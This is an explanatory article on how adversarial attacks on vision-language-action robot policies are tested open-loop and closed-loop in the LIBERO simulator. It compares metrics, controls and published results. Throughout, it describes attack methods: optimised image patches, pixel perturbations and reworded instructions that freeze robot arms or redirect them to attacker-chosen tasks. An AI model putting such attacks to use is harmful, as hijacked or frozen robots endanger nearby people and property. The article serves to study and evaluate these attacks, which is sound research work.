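# Open-loop and closed-loop testing of attacks on robot policies

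## What are open-loop and closed-loop tests of an attack?

A robot policy is a learned program that turns what a robot observes into its next actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output motions for a robot arm. An attacker can change those motions by altering the image or the wording, sometimes so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

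In an open-loop test, researchers give the policy recorded images, once clean and once altered by the attack, and measure how much the output changes. No robot or simulator executes the output, so it cannot affect later images. In a closed-loop test, the attacked policy runs the whole task, often in a simulator, and each action changes what the camera records next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly orders evaluation settings from logged data with no new robot interaction, through simulation, to trials on physical robots.

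### How a VLA moves an arm

An arm under VLA control repeats a short cycle. The cameras take an image, and the policy receives it together with the instruction and usually some readings of the robot's own position. The policy outputs motions, the arm carries them out, and the cameras take a new image. The instruction stays the same throughout, but the policy processes it again in each cycle, as Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues point out in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

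For a typical single arm, one action is seven numbers. Three change the hand's position along the x, y and z axes, three change its rotation about those axes, and one opens or closes the gripper (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*). OpenVLA, the VLA they attacked, picks each position and rotation value from 256 evenly spaced options. Neighbouring options are only about 0.007 apart, so even for a single action, an attack can shift the output by one option and make almost no difference to the arm's behaviour.

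Many current VLAs output several actions at once, called an action chunk, and the arm executes only part of the chunk before the policy gets a new image. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon (how many actions the policy outputs) from the execution horizon (how many the arm carries out before the next query). A short execution horizon lets the policy respond sooner, but it takes more computation and makes the arm switch more often between separately generated chunks.

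Most of the attack studies use *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated tabletop tasks, each with a written instruction. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the simulator counts it as a success when the objects meet a stated goal condition.

In LIBERO, π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, outputs 50 actions per query and by convention executes five of them (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies*). In the protocol that *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) follows, π0 gets two camera views and eight numbers describing the robot's state. It has 220 steps to finish a task in LIBERO-Spatial, where every task is to place a bowl on a plate, and 520 steps in LIBERO-Long. At five actions per query, that allows at most 44 queries in LIBERO-Spatial and 104 in LIBERO-Long, and an attacker who controls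 the camera image can alter it in every query. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, outputs chunks of eight actions at 20 actions per second, so each chunk covers 0.4 seconds.

### What the attacker changes

The attacks that recur in this literature alter either the image or the instruction. One way to alter an image is to change all of it slightly. Each pixel value may then move by at most a fixed amount ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, a pixel at 0.50 can end up anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53. An adversarial patch works the other way round: it leaves most of the image alone and replaces one small region outright, with content that the attacker has optimised to change the policy's output. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, put both into one definition:

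o′ = clip(o + δ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size (whole image)

o′ = (1 − M) ⊙ o + M ⊙ δ (patch)

Here o is the clean image, o′ is the attacked image, and δ is the part the attacker chooses. Clip keeps pixel values within the valid range. M equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, use a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about five percent of the image.

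An attack that alters the instruction does not tamper with the camera images. Puthumanaillam and colleagues require that the new wording still read as the original command and contain no word for what the attacker wants. "Put the bowl on the staove" would meet both requirements, even if the attacker wants the bowl on the plate.

Attacks can also be untargeted, aiming to cause any failure, or targeted, aiming for an action or a task that the attacker chose. Action targets and task targets are very different. The targeted attack of Wang, Han and colleagues pushes chosen components of the action towards a fixed value, which is zero in their experiments. Ye and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the robot completes a different task from the one the user asked for, such as turning on a stove when told to place an object.

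Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), but they define success very differently. For OpenVLA, *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, reports an ASR of 100% for a patch that disrupts the task and 95.4% for an attack that only has to make the arm stand still. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report 91.8% on the same model, but they require that the robot fail the instructed task and also leave the objects where the attacker wanted them. They count only episodes in which the unattacked policy could do both tasks when asked plainly. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) defines ASR as the share of rollouts that do not complete the instructed task. Ranking attacks by these percentages is meaningless unless each is listed with its criterion.

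### The two tests in symbols

Write g for the instruction and π(o, g) for what the policy outputs when it receives image o. An open-loop test takes recorded images o₁, o₂, … oₙ, makes an attacked version of each, and computes

dᵢ = D( π(o′ᵢ, g), π(oᵢ, g) )

where D is some distance, for instance the mean absolute difference across the numbers in the action. The clean image and its attacked version form an image pair, and dᵢ is the action deviation. For an altered instruction the image stays fixed and g changes instead.

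Everything else about the two queries has to match, including any random noise the policy uses. π0 and related policies start each chunk from fresh random noise, as Yang and colleagues describe, so they can output different chunks for the same image. Puthumanaillam and colleagues reused the same noise when they compared outputs for the same observation. Otherwise, part of the measured deviation would come from the random draw rather than the attack.

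A closed-loop test needs two more ingredients: the physical state s, meaning where the arm and the objects are, and the camera R that turns a state into an image. At each step t:

o′ₜ = the attacked version of R(sₜ)

aₜ = π(o′ₜ, g)

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

F is the physics, simulated or real. When the policy outputs actions in chunks, aₜ stands for the few actions the arm executes before the next image. The third line distinguishes the two tests. The next state depends on aₜ, which depends on the alteration, so the attack helps determine the later images it has to work on. In the open-loop formula, the next image is already in the file, so the attack doesn't affect it.

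Closed-loop tests also use a different score, which is how often the robot finishes its task, or the attacker's task, over many rollouts. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) state the attacker's aim in two ways, as the largest possible action deviation D on a single observation or as the lowest task success over complete rollouts. Their attack optimises D because no success label exists while the attacker is still searching for the alteration, but their main results report task success. D is therefore a stand-in for task failure, and whether it is a good one has to be tested.

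### One bowl, tested twice

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a patch affects a policy that should put a bowl on a plate. She has a 100-frame recording of a successful attempt. (The numbers in this example are made up.)

For the open-loop test she takes frame 40, where the open gripper hangs just above the bowl. Given the clean frame, the policy outputs a chunk that lowers the gripper straight down, but given the patched frame, it outputs one that also moves the gripper two centimetres to the left. She records the deviation and goes on to frame 45. Because frame 45 comes from the recording, it shows the gripper where it should be, whatever the policy output for frame 40. By frame 60 the recording shows the bowl in the gripper. She scores the patched output there as well, although a robot with that patch in view might never have picked the bowl up. This kind of test relies on the assumption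 that the robot stays among the states in the data, which *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) identifies as one of two assumptions behind replay-based evaluation. The assumption fails once the robot's own actions affect which states it reaches.

For the closed-loop test, she starts the simulator and lets the patched policy run. At the same point, the gripper moves two centimetres left, and the next image shows it beside the rim of the bowl, with the patch still in view. The policy might then steer back and get the bowl to the plate. The fingers might close on nothing, so that the arm reaches the plate empty. Or the gripper might knock the bowl over, and every later image would show a scene that the recording never contained. The deviation she measured at frame 40 is compatible with all three outcomes.

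### Designs that sit in between

Some studies combine features of both tests. The important differences are where the images come from and whether anything executes the attacked output.

| Design | Source of the images | What the robot executes | What the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate image pairs | A recording | Nothing | Attacked action against clean action |
| Every frame of a recorded trajectory | A recording, in order | Nothing | Each action against a clean or recorded action |
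| Paired actions along an attacked rollout | States that the attack itself produced | The attacked action | Deviation at each of those states |
| Closed-loop test | States that the attack itself produced | The attacked action | The outcome of the task |

*SCULPT-VLA* (2026), a paper about training policies rather than attacking them, gives an example of scoring every frame. At each timestep, the policy receives the recorded observation and the instruction, and the expert's recorded actions serve only as the reference. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to self-driving. They perturb the inputs of trained models on recordings of real intersections and measure how far the predicted path strays from the true one. They reasonably prefer recordings because a purely virtual test misses irregularities of real-world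 data. A longer recording adds coverage, but the test is still open-loop because the images come from somebody else's successful trip.

Wang, Han and colleagues compare the attacked output with the recorded "ground truth" action rather than with the policy's own clean output. Even without an attack, the policy's output differs somewhat from the recording, so their measurement includes the policy's ordinary error as well as the effect of the patch.

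Comparing actions along an attacked rollout comes much closer to a closed-loop test. Wu and colleagues let the patched policy act, and at each chunk boundary they query it on the current state with and without the patch. They count the attack as begun when the difference between the two exceeds, at two boundaries in a row, the 95th percentile of what a patch of the same size with random content produces. Puthumanaillam and colleagues saved the observations from rollouts under an altered instruction, then queried the policy on each observation with the original instruction, the altered one and an explicit statement of the attacker's task. They did this because scoring the policy on images collected beforehand would test the instruction "on the wrong state distribution".

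However, the deviation measured in this design can be close to zero at a state where the task has already failed. Once the bowl has rolled off the table, for example, the policy may output nearly the same action with and without the patch.

### Three uses of the word "open-loop"

Robotics papers use "open-loop" to mean at least three different things. *SCULPT-VLA* uses it to mean scoring on recorded data, and reports "open-loop" results on expert recordings alongside closed-loop results from physical rollouts. Only this use matches the definition above.

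"Open-loop" can also describe how an arm executes a chunk of actions. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy whose arm runs through a chunk "in an open-loop manner", so the later actions are based on an outdated image. A closed-loop test can include this kind of execution. Yang and colleagues, for example, compare "open-loop" stretches of five and twenty actions in complete LIBERO rollouts. In their default configuration, π0's success on LIBERO-Long rose from 81.2% to 86.9% with the longer stretch, so fewer fresh images do not always lower success. The length of the stretch also changes how many images an attacker can alter. Over 520 steps, the limit is 104 images with five actions per query and 26 with twenty, so failure rates measured at different execution horizons reflect different amounts of exposure to the attack.

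Finally, "open-loop" can describe the attacker. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) use "open-loop static attack intervention" for an attack in which the attacker chooses the alteration beforehand and does not react to what the robot does. In their own experiments, a human operator watches the robot and switches between prepared patches to steer it. Ye and colleagues' attacker is open-loop in this sense, because the perturbation stays the same at every query of a rollout. They evaluate the attack closed-loop, though, and the "closed-loop optimization" in their title means that they ran rollouts while constructing the perturbation. Li and colleagues recompute the alteration at every replanning step, which requires live access to the camera feed. They do not claim that the alteration would work as a physical object in front of the lens.

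## What does a test on image pairs measure?

A test on image pairs measures how much an attack changes the policy's output at previously recorded states. Researchers can score this change by comparing the attacked output with a reference action, or by checking whether the output is one the attacker wanted.

### The common scores

Write a for the reference action, a′ for the attacked action, and k for the number of components compared (seven for a whole arm action, three for position alone). The plainest scores are

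mean absolute deviation = (1/k) Σ |a′ⱼ − aⱼ|

mean squared deviation = (1/k) Σ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)²

The mean squared deviation gives more weight to a single large error than the mean absolute deviation does. Suppose one attack shifts all seven components by 0.1 and another shifts one component by 0.7. The mean absolute deviation is 0.1 for both, but the mean squared deviation is 0.01 for the first and 0.07 for the second. If that one component is the gripper, the second attack might well be the one that makes the robot drop the bowl.

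Wang, Han and colleagues use a normalised score, which they call normalised action discrepancy (NAD). It expresses the gap between the attacked action and the recorded one as a relative distance, in percent, over the components that the attack goes after. A normalised score has the general form

(1/k) Σ |a′ⱼ − aⱼ| / Lⱼ

where Lⱼ is a reference length for component j, such as the largest gap possible on that component.

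For a targeted attack, researchers can measure the distance from the attacked output to the target, so that a smaller number means a more successful attack. If the policy outputs discrete tokens, they can also count exact matches:

match rate = (images on which the output equals the target token) / (all images tested)

This criterion is strict, because an output one option away from the target counts as a miss. A freeze rate is calculated the same way, with "no movement" as the target.

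Match rates and freeze rates need a clean baseline, because the policy might output the target without any attack. If the arm has no reason to rotate in a given frame, the clean output for rotation is already close to zero, so an attack that targets zero counts as a success without changing anything.

### One NAD calculation

The following numbers are invented. Each position component can take values from −1 to 1, and L is the distance from the recorded value to the farther end of that range.

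| Component | Recorded action | Attacked output | Gap | L | Gap / L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 25% |
| y | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 20% |
| z | −0.60 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |

The mean of the last column is 21.7%. If L were the full width of the range, which is 2 for every component, the same output would score 14.0%. Two papers that normalise differently could therefore report quite different values for the same attack.

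Now suppose the policy outputs 0.14, −0.10 and −0.52 for the clean image. This output differs slightly from the recording and scores 3.3% without any attack. A reader who sees only the 21.7% can't tell how much of it was there before the patch, and can't convert it to centimetres without knowing how far the arm travels for a command of 1.

### NAD and failure rates side by side

In a paper presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, Wang, Han and colleagues report both open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same patches. They made patches in two settings. In the "simulation" setting, they optimised the patch on LIBERO-Long data against the OpenVLA variant trained for that suite. In the "physical" setting, they used the general OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 real robot trajectories from 24 environments.

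They then tested every patch on four OpenVLA variants, one for each LIBERO suite, running 500 simulated rollouts per suite (ten tasks, 50 attempts each). The failure rates for the "physical" patches also come from simulation. "Physical" refers to the images used to make those patches.

The table below covers their untargeted objectives. UMA, the baseline adapted from attacks on image classifiers, makes the recorded action less probable. UADA is designed to maximize the action discrepancy. UPA optimizes both the direction and the size of the position error. "x" means that the attack was aimed at movement along one axis, and "x, y, z" means all three.

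| Patch made on | Objective | Components | NAD | Failure rate, LIBERO-Long | Failure rate, mean of four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | UMA | x | 14.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | UMA | x, y, z | 11.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | UADA | x | 21.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | UADA | x, y, z | 17.9% | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Long | UPA | x, y, z | 14.5% | 96.8% | 89.7% |
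| BridgeData V2 | UMA | x | 26.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| BridgeData V2 | UMA | x, y, z | 23.8% | 82.0% | 78.8% |
| BridgeData V2 | UADA | x | 32.6% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| BridgeData V2 | UADA | x, y, z | 27.7% | 100% | 100% |
| BridgeData V2 | UPA | x, y, z | 26.9% | 72.8% | 70.7% |

The four variants failed 23.5% of rollouts on average without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise, so the damage comes mostly from the patch's optimised content.

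In this table, a larger NAD does not reliably mean more failures. UADA has the largest NAD in both settings and causes the most failures, or ties for the most. But UPA has a larger NAD than UMA on the same three components and causes fewer failures in both settings. UPA's failure rate is 89.7% against UMA's 99.5% for patches made on LIBERO-Long, and 70.7% against 78.8% for patches made on BridgeData V2. For the BridgeData V2 patches, UADA and UPA differ by less than one percentage point in NAD but by 29 points in failure rate.

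Each BridgeData V2 patch has a much larger NAD than its LIBERO-Long counterpart, but none causes more failures. Wang, Han and colleagues attribute the larger NAD values to the greater variety of the real-world data, which leaves room for larger discrepancies within the validation set. The NAD in a BridgeData V2 row was measured on recorded real images, while the failure rate next to it was measured on other variants of the model in a simulator, so the patch had to transfer to those variants before it could cause failures. The mismatch therefore does not show that NAD is useless.

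The fairest comparison uses patches made and tested on LIBERO-Long, because the model and the tasks match. UMA on three components has the smallest NAD in the table, but it made all 500 rollouts fail. UPA has a somewhat larger NAD and made 484 (96.8%) fail. Four of the five patches made every rollout fail, so the failure rate can't rank them, even though their NAD ranges from 11.4% to 21.0%.

### The targeted results

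For the targeted attack, the same study chose a target value for one or more components and measured how close the output came to it. When the target for x was zero, patches made in the simulation setting led to failure in an average of 99.5% of rollouts.

The supplement by Wang, Han and colleagues repeats the attack with other targets for x:

| Target for x | Distance to target (LIBERO patch) | Failure rate | Distance to target (BridgeData patch) | Failure rate |
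|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 82.5% | 0.055 | 62.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.049 | 87.8% | 0.071 | 68.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.132 | 78.4% | 0.103 | 63.8% |
| −1.0 | 0.107 | 74.2% | 0.121 | 58.3% |

Commanding the arm not to move along an axis caused more failures than commanding it to move at full speed in one direction along that axis, although one might expect the opposite. The failure rates are also hard to reconcile with the distances. An output within about 0.13 of the target 1.0 is still close to full speed, and an arm that moved like that at every step could hardly finish any task, yet 21.6% of the rollouts succeeded. Most likely, the patch did not keep the output near the target throughout those rollouts, especially on the three suites for which it was not made.

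### What the 43% rests on

Wang, Han and colleagues also tested a patch on a real arm, a UR10e with a two-finger gripper and a fixed over-the-shoulder webcam. They report an attack success rate of just over 43%. This is a closed-loop result because the robot executed the attacked policy's actions during the rollouts.

The ICCV supplement explains the 43% figure most clearly, as the average task failure rate over four tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl, and turning a pot upright. The main text gives a total of 100 trials but lists three tasks (grasping, placement and manipulation), which may be the same four tasks grouped differently.

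The researchers included only tasks on which the policy worked without the patch. This is a sensible way to exclude ordinary failures, but the baseline still isn't zero, because a policy that picked up the carrot once can miss it the next time without the patch. The supplement doesn't report a failure rate for repeated clean attempts, a result for a random patch on the real arm, or a breakdown by task. If all 100 trials used the patch, the 43% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction from chance alone.

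The real-arm trials used a UADA patch. UADA had the largest NAD of the three untargeted objectives, and the researchers compared the 43% failure rate on the real arm with a 100% failure rate in simulation. Neither the NAD nor the simulated failure rate was enough to predict the 43%.

### FreezeVLA and the rate of no movement

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) study an attack that makes the policy output no movement. They argue that a stopped robot can be as dangerous as a misdirected one, for instance during surgery, and that an operator might mistake it for a robot on standby.

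Their attacker knows the model's parameters but not the instruction the user will give, so the altered image has to work across many instructions. The researchers optimised each image against 20 reference instructions, which they reworded during optimisation to make them harder to defeat. Then they tested each image with the original task instruction. No pixel could change by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of its range.

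They tested three VLAs on images from the four LIBERO suites. The table gives the average share of images that froze each policy.

| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Optimised for one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Optimised for 20 randomly sampled instructions | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| FreezeVLA, with instructions written by a language model | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

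The headline figure, 76.2%, is the mean of the bottom row. Most of the gain on OpenVLA comes from using many instructions, and the rewording adds little there. On SpatialVLA, the freeze rate was nearly zero when pixels could change by 1/255 and above 95% when they could change by 8/255.

All of these rates are measured on single frames. *FreezeVLA* defines attack success as the share of adversarial images that induce "a consistent paralysis state", and the images come from the LIBERO validation data. The September 2025 version reports no rollouts or task success rates, so "consistent" refers to the effect of one image under different instructions, not to an arm observed standing still for a whole task.

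Wang, Li and colleagues argue that freezing would last because the camera sees nearly the same scene again if the arm doesn't move, so the same alteration should keep working. They add that attacks which cause wrong movements often shift the viewpoint and so undo their own effect. This makes freezing one of the more plausible cases for extending a single-frame result to a whole task. However, the argument applies only once the arm has stopped. To stop it, the attacker needs an altered version of whatever image the camera takes at that moment, and the researchers computed each of theirs over 100 optimisation steps on a stored image. People and objects can also move while the arm stands still. The outcome also depends on how the robot's controller handles an empty output, since it could hold the arm's position or query the policy again.

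The definition of freezing also differs between models. For OpenVLA it is a special "do nothing" token, and for SpatialVLA and π0 it is the token that ends an action sequence. But the same paper lists π0's action output as continuous, and a continuous output has no obvious end token, so it is unclear what a frozen π0 would do on a robot. Random noise "froze" OpenVLA on 8.3% of images, and on 16.2% of those from LIBERO-Spatial. OpenVLA may output "do nothing" on some clean frames too, but the results table has no row for clean frames to confirm this.

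### What image pairs do well

The main strength of an image pair is that the robot's state, the objects and the instruction are the same in both halves. If the researcher also fixes the random noise, any difference between the two outputs must come from the alteration. A closed-loop test loses this control after the first action, because the attacked and clean robots then see different scenes. If they act differently at step 50, the cause may be the patch or a difference in the arm's position.

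This attribution works best with a third image that has a random patch in the same place. Comparing the clean and patched images measures the whole effect of having that patch in view, including whatever it covers up. The random patch separates the effect of the optimised content from the effect of having any patch there. In the LIBERO-Spatial rollouts of Wang, Han and colleagues, random noise alone raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 28.8%, so a small effect from a patch on that suite might have little to do with its optimised content.

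Testing on image pairs also lets researchers use gradients. An action deviation is a smooth function of the model's output, or the researcher can make it one, so someone with the model's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects it. Task success is a yes-or-no result at the end of a rollout, after many steps of physics, and does not provide such a gradient. Defenders can also use gradients to search for the worst small change to a given frame instead of waiting to come across it.

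Testing an image pair also takes only two queries to the policy, with no simulator or robot, whereas each row of the failure-rate table above took 2,000 rollouts. A researcher can therefore test many patch positions, pixel limits and instructions on thousands of frames, and keep the rollouts for the cases that look interesting.

Finally, a test on image pairs can use real images. The recordings in BridgeData V2 show the lighting, clutter and camera noise of actual rooms, which a simulator reproduces only roughly. Anyone with the recordings can alter an image and measure how a policy's output changes, without owning the robot used to record it.

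### What the score leaves out

An action deviation does not show how much error the task can tolerate. In one rollout in the supplement by Wang, Han and colleagues, a patch was meant to hold the hand's rotation about the x axis at zero, but the arm still picked up the bowl because the task needed no change of orientation. The researchers call such an action component redundant and say this is why the attack often fails.

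Their explanation is only partly convincing. It fits the LIBERO-Object results, where the same kind of patch led to failure in just 37.4% of rollouts. But this kind of patch led to failure in 94.0% of rollouts in LIBERO-Spatial, the suite that contains this bowl task. If the rotation is redundant there, something else must have gone wrong in most of those rollouts. The patch probably disturbed other components too, which a score computed only on the target component would miss.

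An average over frames also hides the stage of the task at which the deviations occur. For example, a recording might have 100 frames, five of which show the grasp. If one attack causes a deviation of 0.6 in those five frames and 0.02 in the rest, and another causes 0.049 in every frame, both average 0.049. A researcher can avoid this problem by reporting deviations separately for reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing, which takes no extra work if the recording has those labels.

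A test on image pairs omits later observations, as in the bowl example. The size of a deviation also doesn't show whether successive errors point the same way. Twenty errors of 0.1 have a mean absolute deviation of 0.1 whether they all point left and add up, or alternate between left and right and largely cancel.

A test on image pairs also leaves out contact, because the effect of the policy's command depends on what the hand is touching. Moving an extra centimetre downwards has little effect in free air, but it presses the fingers into the table if they are already touching it. An image pair from each situation could have exactly the same score.

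The last gap is in which frames the researcher samples, because an attacked robot can reach states that the recordings don't contain. In rollouts with UPA patches, Wang, Han and colleagues saw the hand move completely out of the camera's view. Recordings of good attempts contain few or no frames like that, and adding more recordings of the same kind would not supply them. The average deviation could therefore be precise but describe states that the attacked robot leaves within the first few seconds.

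## What does a LIBERO rollout measure, and what does it cost?

A closed-loop test includes whatever states the attacked robot reaches, but LIBERO records only whether the attempt succeeded. The result depends on how the simulator defines success, how many steps it allows and where the objects start.

### From lifelong learning to a test for VLAs

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should keep its old skills while using them to learn new ones. They wanted to know which kinds of knowledge carry over, so three of its task suites each vary one thing. LIBERO-Spatial has two identical bowls, and only their positions show which one the robot should put on the plate. In LIBERO-Object, the robot moves a different object in each task. In LIBERO-Goal, the goal changes while the objects and their layout stay the same. A fourth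 suite of 100 tasks mixes all of these, and its ten long tasks form LIBERO-Long.

People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated arm. In the original experiments, the researchers trained small policies on the tasks in sequence and tested them on each task with 20 rollouts of at most 600 steps. They scored the policies by success rate in these rollouts rather than by error on the demonstrations, because the learning method with the lowest error sometimes had a poor success rate.

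VLA researchers have mostly dropped the lifelong-learning part of LIBERO. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations for one suite, or for all four, and then test it on the same tasks. This tests whether the policy can repeat familiar tasks from slightly different starting states. LIBERO supplies 50 starting states for each of a suite's ten tasks, so researchers usually run 500 rollouts per suite. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) ran all 2,000 rollouts on each of seven policies, with limits of 220, 280, 300 and 520 steps for the four suites. At 20 actions per second, those limits allow 11 to 26 seconds of robot time per rollout.

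Their results also show that a high score now does little to distinguish policies. π0.5, a successor to π0, has 4.14 billion parameters and completed 96.2% of the rollouts. MINERVA has 0.54 million parameters and receives only the task number, not the wording of an instruction, yet it completed 93.9%.

### Which end states count as success

Liu and colleagues print the complete file for one task, "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". Its goal has two conditions:

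Open(top drawer) and In(bowl, top drawer)

The simulator ends the rollout as soon as both conditions are true at the same time. The scene also contains a plate, which isn't part of the goal.

| State of the scene | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawer open, bowl inside | Success |
| Drawer open, bowl inside, plate knocked onto the floor | Success |
| Bowl inside, but the drawer not far enough out to count as open | Failure |
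| Drawer open, bowl on top of the cabinet | Failure |
| Drawer open, bowl still in the gripper above it at the last step | Failure |
| Drawer closed, arm never moved | Failure |

The goal specifies only where objects end up, so a rollout can still count as a success if the robot hits the cabinet on the way. Detecting the collision requires a separate safety metric. The result also excludes anything the arm would have done after the goal was met.

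### Four problems with the failure rate

The failure rate is the share of rollouts that don't reach the goal within the step limit. It includes failures that would have happened without any attack. In the clean rollouts of Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, OpenVLA failed 16.0% of the time in LIBERO-Spatial and 45.2% of the time in LIBERO-Long. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of successes that the attack removed:

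(attacked failure rate − clean failure rate) / (1 − clean failure rate)

An attack that raised the failure rate to 60% in both suites would remove 52% of the successes in Spatial but only 27% in Long.

The clean success rate has to come from the same setup as the attacked one. For π0 on LIBERO-Long, Yang and colleagues measured a clean success rate of 81.2%. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 59.2%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* lists 85.2%, taken from published evaluations, with a warning that the protocols may differ. If Xu and colleagues had used 85.2% as their baseline, they would have attributed 26 percentage points of failure to their attack that occurred without it.

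A robot that is about to set the bowl down when the rollout times out at step 220 also gets the same score as one that threw the bowl or never moved. A patch that only slows the arm down could therefore raise the failure rate considerably, and a limit of 600 steps might turn many of those failures into successes. Reporting how far each failed rollout got would separate these cases.

Averages over a suite can also hide differences between tasks. A 90% success rate may mean that the policy succeeds nine times out of ten on every task, or that it always succeeds on nine of the ten tasks and never on the other. Such differences are common. One of the small policies that Liu and colleagues trained on many tasks at once turned on a stove in every test rollout, but in another kitchen scene it never got the black bowl onto the plate. An attack that raises a suite's failure rate by ten points may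 have broken a single task completely, which only per-task results would show.

The remaining problem is that a patch might cover the bowl. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes hide important objects, so some of the failures could come from the blocked view rather than from the patch's optimised content.

### Random patches and a picture of an arm

As with image pairs, the natural control is a patch of random noise. Xu and colleagues ran it on three policies. These are some of their failure rates, each an average over three runs of the suite:

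| Policy and suite | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Long | 48.1% | 74.9% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 4.9% | 28.1% | 86.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 2.0% | 15.9% | 52.3% |
| π0, Long | 40.8% | 51.9% | 70.7% |
| π0, Spatial | 3.5% | 4.0% | 29.8% |

An unoptimised patch produces about half of the increase from the clean rate to the attacked rate for OpenVLA on Long (first row), but almost none of it for π0 on Spatial (last row). A paper that reported only the clean and attacked rates would therefore overstate the effect of optimising the patch for OpenVLA on Long, but barely for π0 on Spatial.

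Most of the random patch's effect probably came from the way unfamiliar noise affected OpenVLA's image encoder, rather than from occlusion. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues retrained the encoder so that its output would change less when a patch was in view. Before the retraining, a random patch raised the failure rate by between 11 and 27 points, depending on the suite. Afterwards it changed the rate by at most 1.5 points, even though it hid just as much of the scene.

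The effect of a random patch also differs between studies. Xu and colleagues found that a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate, averaged over the four suites, from 25.3% to 46.7%. Fu and colleagues found a rise from 25.6% to only 31.9%, although both patches covered about 5% of the image. The type of noise and the position of the patch may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a study can't substitute another paper's random-patch control for its own.

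Fu and colleagues added a second control, an ordinary picture of a robot arm with no optimisation at all. They include it because optimised patches often end up looking like robot arms, and they argue that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Averaging their results over the four suites gives these failure rates:

| Policy | Clean | Random noise | Arm image |
|---|---|---|---|
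| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 31.9% | 50.1% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% |

The arm image had its largest effect on the OpenVLA variant for LIBERO-Spatial, which failed 16.0% of clean rollouts, 26.8% with random noise and 66.2% with the arm image. Fu and colleagues had optimised eight patches against this variant, using the attack objectives of Wang, Han and colleagues. Three of the eight caused fewer failures than the plain arm image. One of those three, a UPA patch, had a failure rate of 55.4%, but Xu and colleagues report 99.1% for their own UPA patch on the same suite. The comparison may therefore partly reflect how well each team optimised its patches.

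Fu and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that robot-arm features are a universal weak point. For patches made on real images and tested in simulation, the arm image had an average failure rate of 23.45% over twelve models, while the eight optimised baselines scored between 18% and 21%. These averages are correct, but the lead over the best baseline comes entirely from the OpenVLA-Spatial column. Without that column, the arm image averages 19.56% and the best baseline 19.62%. The table also gives no average for clean rollouts. Their failure rate works out at about 13%, so more than half of each reported average is failure that happens without a patch. The arm image is a very useful control for OpenVLA, but it is much less informative about UniVLA and CronusVLA, which it hardly affected.

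### Why the starting states should match

Some starting states are harder than others. If the bowl is closer to the edge of the arm's reach in the attacked rollouts than in the clean ones, the failure rate will rise for reasons unrelated to the attack. Running both conditions from the same saved states avoids this problem, if the simulator restores them exactly.

Matching also gives the researcher more information. Let b be the number of starting states from which the clean policy succeeds and the attacked one fails, and let c be the number for which it is the other way round. With n pairs, the success rate falls by (b − c)/n, and the standard error of this difference is

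√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

As an invented example, suppose that a policy succeeds from 450 of 500 states without the attack and from 400 with it. It succeeds only without the attack from 60 states (b) and only with the attack from 10 (c). The success rate drops by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Two separate sets of 500 rollouts with the same success rates would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and they wouldn't show that the policy succeeded from 10 states only when attacked.

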